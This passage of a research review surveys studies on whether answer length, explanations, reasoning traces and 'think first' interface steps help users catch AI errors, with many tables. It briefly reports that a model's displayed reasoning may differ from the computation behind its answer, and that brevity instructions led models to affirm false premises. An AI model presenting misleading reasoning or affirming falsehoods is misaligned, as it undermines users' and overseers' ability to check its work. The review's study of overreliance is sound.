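Warren and colleagues suggest erring on the side of low confidence, because people consider it worse to follow bad advice than to miss good advice. That makes sense for drug doses, but on everyday questions it would lead an assistant to hedge on many correct answers, and a good assistant would need to do that far less often. It would also help if users checked hedged answers instead of rejecting them, since most hedged answers from a good model will be correct.

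## Are shorter answers better for the user's judgement?

Nobody has found an answer length that reliably helps people judge whether an AI is right. In one experiment, people were best at spotting errors in medium-length answers, but the study was too small and too loosely controlled to be conclusive. There is better evidence that asking for brevity can harm the answer itself. When researchers told 17 models to be concise, 11 became significantly worse at rejecting false claims in a question.

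### Two opposite effects

Short answers could help because they leave the user more to work out and don't reassure her by their length. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, but were no better at telling when the long ones were wrong.

More detail also makes an AI more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people in the US to judge a series of statements before and after reading an AI's response. Responses with at least two facts, two sources and statistics changed people's beliefs more than responses with one fact and one source. On matters of opinion, the AI took the participant's side half the time and the opposite side the other half, yet people ended up agreeing with it 65% of the time. On matters of fact, the AI was always right, so the study can't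 show whether detail makes people accept wrong answers. Changing one's mind after seeing more evidence is also often reasonable.

Short answers could harm judgement by leaving out what a user needs to notice a mistake. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice she has to give before moving out. If the assistant replies only "One month", she has no reasoning to check. If it adds "because your tenancy renews every month", she can see the mistake, because she signed a contract for a year. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for checking AI answers, similarly notes that concise supporting material can leave out important information.

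Both effects could be real, because the result depends on what the extra words contain. A reason the user can check is useful, but a paragraph of fluent background may make an answer look better researched without making it easier to check.

### The case for medium-length answers

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals whether each of 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions was correct. One question was whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each answer consisted of a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards sorted them into thirds by length.

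The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of answer | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The intervals for wrong answers are wide, and the one for medium-length answers overlaps both of the others. Guessing would have been right half the time, and people did only about that well with medium-length answers. They did worse with short and long answers because they tended to go along with the AI.

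The most serious problem is that each question came with an answer of only one length, so the apparent effect of length may be an effect of the question. Each length group contained, on average, just over two of the seven wrong answers. A single error that was unusually easy to spot could explain much of the lead for medium-length answers. The statistical model allowed for differences in question difficulty, but it can't reliably separate difficulty from length with so few questions. Friedman and colleagues propose a better test, which would present the same information in versions of about 50, 100 and 150 words.

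The planted errors were also unusual because the reasoning was sound and the conclusion contradicted it, so a careful reader could catch the mistake without knowing the subject. One participant wrote that "there is a switch at the end". When a model makes its own mistake, its reasoning often supports the wrong conclusion, and readers need outside knowledge to catch it. The longest answer was only 150 words, so the study didn't test how people handle a reply that fills the screen. Friedman and colleagues recommend limiting length unless the user asks for more, which may be good advice, but these results only weakly support it.

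### Signs of confusion in real conversations

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations about money or health, which US users of ChatGPT and Gemini were paid to share for research. The researchers used software to detect when users repeated or reworded an earlier request, and when they said a reply was confusing. They then tested which features of the preceding replies were associated with each sign.

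| Feature of the replies | Repeated requests | Complaints of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Fewer | No consistent link |
| More varied vocabulary | Fewer | No clear link |
| Shorter words and sentences | No clear link | Slightly more |
| More information per word | No clear link | No clear link |
| More lists, headings, bold type and emojis | More | Fewer in health, no clear link in finance |

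Users repeated requests less often when replies were longer, perhaps because longer replies left less out. The odds of a repeated request were roughly a quarter lower with an extra 100 words.

Some features of the replies mattered only in combination. In the finance conversations, longer replies went with less confusion if they contained little information per word, but with more confusion if they contained a lot. In both domains, varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when replies were short. This link weakened as replies got longer and, in the finance conversations, had disappeared by about 600 words. Wang and colleagues conclude that a general instruction to be concise could remove explanations that people need, while an instruction to be comprehensive could produce long, dense replies.

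Complaints about confusing replies also varied with the user's goal. When users were trying to learn about finance, the odds of a complaint were about 2.6 times as high as in conversations without that aim. When they were looking up a simple fact, the odds were about 25% lower. So the same reply length is unlikely to suit both someone checking a tax rate and someone learning how pensions work.

These links may not be causal. People who ask for long replies may differ from people who ask for short ones. The researchers also averaged reply length over the whole conversation if the user never repeated a request, but only over the replies before the repetition if the user did. If replies tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, this difference alone would make long replies look better.

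More importantly, these measures only detect difficulty that users notice. If someone believes a short, wrong answer, they have no reason to ask again. So fewer repeated requests could mean that people understood the answers better or that they questioned them less.

### What happens when a model has to be brief

The length of an answer can also affect whether it is right. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, gave models questions based on satirical stories in English, French and Spanish. One asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections, though no such plan existed. Some instructions told the model only to answer questions, while others told it to answer concisely, briefly or in a few words. Each model received roughly 440 prompts of each kind.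 A panel of three of the tested models judged whether the answers presented the made-up story as fact.

Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly worse with the concise instructions, and the largest drop was 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) attributes the result to the number of words a correction takes. To correct a false premise, a model has to point out the mistake, explain it and give accurate information, whereas it can go along with the premise in a single word, such as "Italy".

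A lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "No country, that story was satire" takes only six words. Asking for an answer in a few words may also encourage a model to assume that the question has a short answer. The researchers didn't test these explanations against each other. If the assumption is the problem, developers might be able to keep replies short by telling the model to check the premise first, but if space is the problem, they would have to allow longer replies.

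Instructions to be concise can make false answers more common, but a long false answer may be more convincing than a short one. The wrong answer that Le Jeune and colleagues give as an example names Italy, cites the newspaper *Le Monde*, and describes a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister. Most users would probably find that harder to doubt than the single word "Italy".

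The models in this test are now old, and none of them was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem before it answers. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports Giskard's later tests, which included reasoning models and newer systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that users stated openly, but no better at handling leading questions and subtle false premises. Berenstein gives no new results for instructions to be concise, so the size of their effect on current models is unknown.

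### Do length limits reduce accuracy in general?

False premises are a special case, and results on other tasks are mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail", and text between its actions to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of testing, but after users complained about the assistant's quality, it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company removed the instruction four days after introducing it, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The drop was small and concerned programming, but it occurred even though the instruction allowed exceptions.

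*BenchOverflow* (2026) also found that reminding models to be concise reduced the share of fully correct answers. Several models gave more partial answers instead, which suggests they mainly cut supporting detail. Losing that detail would matter little to someone who only wanted the conclusion, but it would make the answer harder to check.

The main evidence for brevity comes from Hakim (2026), *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Out of 1,485 standard test problems, Hakim found 115 on which large models did worse than small ones. Limiting answers to 50 words on maths problems and 10 on reading questions raised the large models' accuracy on those 115 from 40% to about 66%. Hakim attributes this to large models elaborating too much and introducing errors as they do so.

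However, the choice of problems probably exaggerates the benefit. Because the large models had done badly on all 115, many other changes to the prompt might have raised their scores too. Hakim didn't test the limits on the remaining 1,370 problems, where brevity might do harm. Even among the 115, the large models didn't catch up at all on reading comprehension, which requires combining information from several sentences.

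The harm may depend on how hard developers push for brevity. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) describes a small medical model that researchers trained with three strengths of penalty for long answers. All three cut the average length by 73–75%. With no penalty, the model got 40.8% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right. It got 44.0% with the mildest penalty, an improvement that could be chance, 31.9% with the middle one and 4.6% with the strongest. Because accuracy varied so much at nearly the same average length, developers can't judge from the length of the replies whether a penalty is safe.

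Quality scores can also mislead developers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 50 questions from supplied text, either in one short sentence or in detail, and each answer was scored for how faithful it was to the text. The short answers scored higher, but the detailed answers scored higher after an adjustment for length. A short answer makes fewer claims and so has fewer chances to go wrong, even if the model has used its sources no better.

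### Bullets, headings and bold type

No published experiment appears to have tested whether bullets, headings or bold type change how well people reason about a chatbot's answer. A list might help readers check claims one at a time, but it might also leave out words like "because" and "unless" that show how the claims are connected.

The closest evidence concerns highlighting. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which the model highlighted the facts it had taken from the question. The highlights helped people decide faster whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right, but also made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly found that shading words to mark them as doubtful increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Ordinary bold type could have a similar effect, but it usually marks important words rather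 than facts taken from the question.

The evidence from real conversations is also inconclusive. In the health conversations, each additional formatting element per 30 words was associated with 12% higher odds of a repeated request but 22% lower odds of a complaint about a confusing reply. The increase in repeated requests may occur because models use more lists for complicated questions, which people are more likely to ask twice whatever the layout.

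### Short answers that expand on request

A chat interface could give a short answer first and expand it when the user asks, so that one length wouldn't have to suit everyone. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tried a version of this with 16 people, most of them from universities. Participants explored unfamiliar science topics for 15 minutes with an ordinary chat and 15 minutes with one that had a slider under each reply. The slider offered five versions of the reply, from simplest to most complex, and the simpler ones were generally shorter.

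Thirteen of the 16 participants appreciated the flexibility. In the ordinary chat, 13 found that replies sometimes had too much or too little information or jargon, and seven typed requests for the level they wanted. The study recorded what people liked, but didn't test what they understood or whether they could spot errors. No experiment seems to have measured how well people reason with expandable answers.

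The longer versions also have to contain more information. Panigrahi and August had several models write five versions of the answer to each of 98 scientific questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 made each version longer than the last for 99% of the questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best at varying the amount of jargon, increased the number of facts at every step for only a third of the questions. A user who asks for more detail may therefore get a longer answer with no more information to check.

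An expandable answer also works only if people expand it. In Melumad and Yun's experiment with live links, only about one person in four opened any, and people may treat a "more detail" button the same way. The short version would therefore need to include anything that could change the user's decision, such as a correction to her question, a serious doubt about the answer, or the assumption the tenant in the earlier example needed to see.

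## Do explanations and visible reasoning help users catch errors?

An explanation helps people catch an AI's mistakes if they check it and if checking it takes less work than solving the problem. Few chatbot explanations are that easy to check. In several experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Summaries of a chatbot's reasoning made people trust and enjoy the chatbot more but did not improve their answers. Little evidence so far suggests that discussing an explanation works better than reading one.

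### Explanations that made people agree more

Research on explaining AI began before chatbots, with programs that made a single recommendation, such as whether to grant a loan. Researchers hoped that people who saw the reasons would know when to reject the recommendation, and many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. But as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI in those studies was more accurate on its own than people were, with or without its help. Anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their accuracy, even if they ignored the reasons.

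Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Everyone who got the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

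On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting its choice reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

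The book reviews were a partial exception. Highlights supporting the AI's choice improved accuracy on these reviews by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of its mistakes on them without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

The team also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure of its recommendation. People then agreed less with those recommendations but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer.

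### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. This would explain why earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance, without assuming, as work by Buçinca and colleagues had suggested, that people have to be forced to think about them.

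The researchers tested the idea in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one of them. Its accuracy was usually 80%. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn through the maze, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the largest mazes, people who saw a line tracing the AI's route to its chosen exit accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the exit. In smaller mazes, the line made no clear difference, probably because people could solve those without much help. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

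Explanations in chat are usually text, so the results for written explanations are especially relevant. Some participants got the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze one step at a time. They relied on wrong answers about as much as people who got no explanation. The route was equally accurate in both forms, but the written one took much more work to check.

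Every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible mistake, but a chatbot can support a wrong answer with reasons that are all true. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Fok and Weld had both worked on Bansal's experiments.

Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer at a glance. But suppose it says that a film review is positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The AI may really have based its answer on that sentence, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The reader can find this out only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

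Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published results. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. This pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published.

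An explanation may also let users check only part of an answer. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, users can tell that this route fails, but not whether another one reaches the exit. No explanation could settle some questions in advance, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend.

### Explanations in a chatbot's answers

Chatbots usually include supporting details when they answer factual questions, even if the user doesn't ask for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of these details in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier experiment on phrases such as "I'm not sure".

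In the experiment, 308 US adults answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Some gave only the answer, while others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The last column of the table shows how often people answered correctly overall, whether by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

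| Reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the study used questions that most people get wrong and the AI's mistakes sounded plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Source links increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

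Greater agreement can improve people's accuracy when the assistant is usually right. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an assistant that was right nine times out of ten, they would be correct about 72% of the time with explanations and 63% without. They would still catch fewer of its mistakes with explanations.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or links, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. A chat window makes it easy to ask follow-up questions, but this doesn't help people catch errors if an explanation leaves them feeling they have nothing to ask.

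Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because the contradictions were few and the researchers hadn't planted them, differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

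Still, about seven in ten people accepted an answer whose explanation undermined it. In the Brazil example, they only had to notice that 213 is about half of 430. Making an explanation easy to check is evidently not enough if people don't check it. Participants received the same pay however they answered, so they had little reason to be careful. The bonuses in the maze experiment suggest that people check more when they have something to lose by making a mistake.

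### Reasoning traces

Many chatbots now show users a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, and companies often present this as a way to make the model more transparent. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether traces help people solve problems and judge how well they have done. Their 559 participants each worked through ten LSAT-style logic problems with access to a chatbot. In one problem, participants had to choose the statement that most closely paralleled Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

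Every participant had to send the chatbot at least one message about each problem. One group saw only its answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning followed by the answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored five out of ten.

| Average per person | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
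|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The fairest comparison is between people who saw the summaries and people who saw only the answers, because both groups used GPT-5. The summaries made people trust the chatbot more and find it more appealing (more interesting, exciting and novel). But people who saw them did not solve significantly more problems (p = 0.639).

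People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. But their traces came from a different model, and only they had to press a button to see the answer. The length of the traces, the model's writing style or the button could each have lowered their scores. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the drop more striking, but they didn't test its effect separately.

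All three groups overestimated how many problems they had solved. Every group guessed about eight, but the full-trace group had solved fewer than the others, so its overestimate was the largest. Neither kind of trace helped people tell which of their answers were right. The AUC for their confidence was between 0.56 and 0.59 in every group, little better than guessing.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.18).

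Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot help explain these results. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mainly took their answers from it, as did 28% of the summary group. One person with full traces "just followed exactly what it suggested". Only 21% of people with full traces and 29% of those with summaries described comparing the model's reasoning with their own. About one in ten people with full traces found them too long or confusing, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them.

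Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account predicts that explanations reduce overreliance more when they are easier to check. Following a long trace through an LSAT problem can take as much work as solving the problem, so a full trace should help very little. Fernandes and colleagues treat the full-trace result as evidence against the account because they take it to predict the opposite, that effortful explanations reduce overreliance.

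### From enjoyment to overestimation

Fernandes and colleagues also looked at two possible reasons why people who see traces might overestimate themselves. A trace might make people trust the chatbot more and therefore feel surer of the answers they reached with it. Or it might make the exchange more enjoyable, which they might take as a sign that they were doing well. The second explanation fits the research on processing fluency.

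In the analysis, both kinds of trace raised appeal by 0.45 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of appeal was associated with a 0.15 standard deviation increase in people's overestimates. Multiplying these gives an estimated increase in overestimation through appeal of about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of one problem. Trust also rose, but it no longer clearly predicted overestimation once the analysis accounted for appeal.

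Enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in overestimation between people who saw the full reasoning trace and people who saw only answers. People who saw summaries didn't overestimate themselves significantly more than people who saw only answers (p = 0.546), so there was hardly any difference for enjoyment to explain.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Participants rated the chatbot after finishing all ten problems, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed it more. Trust and appeal were closely correlated (r = 0.65), so their effects are hard to separate. A better test would vary how pleasant the same reasoning is to read and measure whether people's estimates of their scores change.

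### Does a trace show how the model reached its answer?

Fernandes and colleagues cite research showing that a trace can look like a record of the model's thinking yet differ from the computation that produced the answer. Fok and Weld consider this less important to someone checking a single answer than whether the explanation lets that person verify it. A valid proof shows that an answer is right even if the model found it some other way. But when users can't check the steps, a tidy trace is little evidence that the model worked carefully.

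Another approach is to make the trace easier to inspect and correct. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that displays a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can edit or delete any part, and the system pauses to prompt them for missing context. In a study with 16 people, participants felt more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions than with a simpler editable display. However, the prototype is meant for decisions that involve personal trade-offs, and feeling more aware of a model's assumptions doesn't necessarily mean that users catch its factual errors.

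### Does it help to discuss an explanation?

Unlike a fixed display, a chatbot can answer questions about its explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps users of explainable AI, or XAI. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw the advice without any explanation. Another could explore explanations on a dashboard, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most and what change would have reversed the recommendation. Two groups got the same kinds of explanation through a scripted chat with buttons and menus, and for one of these groups the chat also referred to each person's own reasons. The last group could type questions to an assistant running on GPT-4.

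| Explanation | Accuracy | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept own answer when only they were right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat using their reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

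All the explanations made people more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI disagreed. People who could question GPT-4 did this most often, and significantly more often than people who used the dashboard. They also spent almost three times as long on the study as people with no explanation, but were about equally accurate. The AI gave each person only three wrong recommendations, so the figures for how often people kept a right answer are based on few cases. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan. Still, there is no sign here that free conversation helped people resist bad advice.

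The abstract of the paper by He and colleagues reports that conversation improved people's understanding of the AI, but the paper's statistical tests don't support this. The groups with explanations gave similar ratings of how well they understood the AI. People who used GPT-4 were less accurate than the dashboard and scripted-chat groups at identifying which facts the AI relied on most. The paper suggests that interactive explanations create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a system better than they do.

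A smaller experiment found no difference between conversation and fixed text. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw graphs of how the model used facts such as temperature and time of day. Half could ask a chatbot about the graphs, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. After a practice round with feedback, everyone made new predictions without the chatbot or the list.

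Predictions were off by an average of 101 rentals in the chatbot group and 98 in the other, compared with 121 for the model. The chatbot group correctly identified 34% of the places where the model was most wrong, and the other group identified 31%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. None of the differences between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, but with 42 people they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also made only limited use of the help available. Because everyone had some form of help, we can't tell from this experiment whether either form was better than the graphs alone.

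In both experiments, the chatbot was explaining another model's output, but in a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people question ChatGPT about its own answers. Participants answered three questions each, then tried them again after seeing suggested prompts such as "Explain step by step" and "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 second attempts. In the other three, they replaced a wrong answer with a right one. ChatGPT had switched to the right answer in two of those cases. In the third, it was wrong both times, and the participant reached the right answer by questioning it.

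## Do users reason better when the interface makes them think first?

Making people think before they accept an AI's answer helps them reject wrong answers. It probably also makes them reject some right ones, and in the best-known experiment it didn't increase the number of correct decisions overall. Thinking first has clearer benefits when users want to learn or remember something, or have enough time to form their own view. But it takes effort, and people who find it annoying look for ways to avoid it.

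### How often people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of one's own reasoning. Their three experiments used seven puzzles of a type that quickly brings a wrong answer to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

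In the first experiment, 238 people could open a GPT-4o chat beside each puzzle and 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

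The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles where they never opened it. Compared with working alone, accuracy was therefore about 14 percentage points lower with a wrong chatbot and about 25 points higher with a right one.

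These figures also don't measure how hard people thought. When the chatbot is wrong, someone who reads its explanation carefully and is convinced will give the same answer as someone who copies it without reading. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (an average of 77%, against 65% for people working alone), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Getting more wrong answers from it didn't significantly reduce their confidence.

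The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of puzzles they solved from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), so there is no good evidence that time pressure made them less critical of the chatbot.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. All 450 also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

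| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback more than doubled how often people who opened the chat rejected a wrong answer, from 20.0% to 42.3%. But they raised scores at least as much on the puzzle without a chatbot, so people may have been trying harder at everything. Even with reward and feedback, people scored almost 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. People received the reward and feedback together, so either could explain most of the effect. Feedback would have quickly shown people that this chatbot was unreliable, which ordinary users often don't find out.

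### Deciding first, waiting, or asking for the answer

Developers can change what users have to do before they see an answer. Interface steps that do this are called cognitive forcing functions. Such functions have also been used in medicine, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate content and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

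In one forcing design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the interface displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing design |
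|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI named | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: also chose the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but when the AI was wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people who had never seen its mistake. Over all the meals, they did no better than people who saw the suggestion at once, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient on roughly 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for the other group. This difference is only an estimate from rounded figures, but it is consistent with a forcing step making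 people doubt good advice as well as bad.

The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another. But each person tried only two of the designs in the study, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Developers can't conclude that a 30-second wait works as well as asking users for a first answer.

People found the forcing designs more complex and liked them a little less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), though the difference in liking could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, which is stronger evidence of a trade-off.

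### Questions about an AI's plan

Reviewing a report that an assistant has written is very different from choosing an ingredient from a list. Many assistants now show a plan before they carry out a long task, and users could in principle catch a misunderstanding at that stage. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing questions help people catch such problems. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

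One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

People who answered the assumptions question overlooked fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, without adding to people's mental load. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", the comparison a developer would care about. Asking both questions didn't help significantly either.

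In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. This analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. The researchers may have reversed the codes for right and wrong in the adjusted analysis. If so, it would support the assumptions question, but the results conflict as published.

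The control group may also have been more thoughtful than ordinary users. Like everyone else in the study, they had to rate how ready the draft was before proceeding, then rate it again and write feedback, with a bonus for good feedback. Because the task already required so much reflection, one more question had less effect. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so their opinions weren't a good guide to which question worked.

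### Using the chatbot at the start or at the end

Another way to make people think first is to withhold the chatbot for part of the task. Zhi, Kumar and Lee did this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in return for dropping all lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to explain their decision in an essay.

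Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay using seven documents. A chatbot with access to all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

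| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

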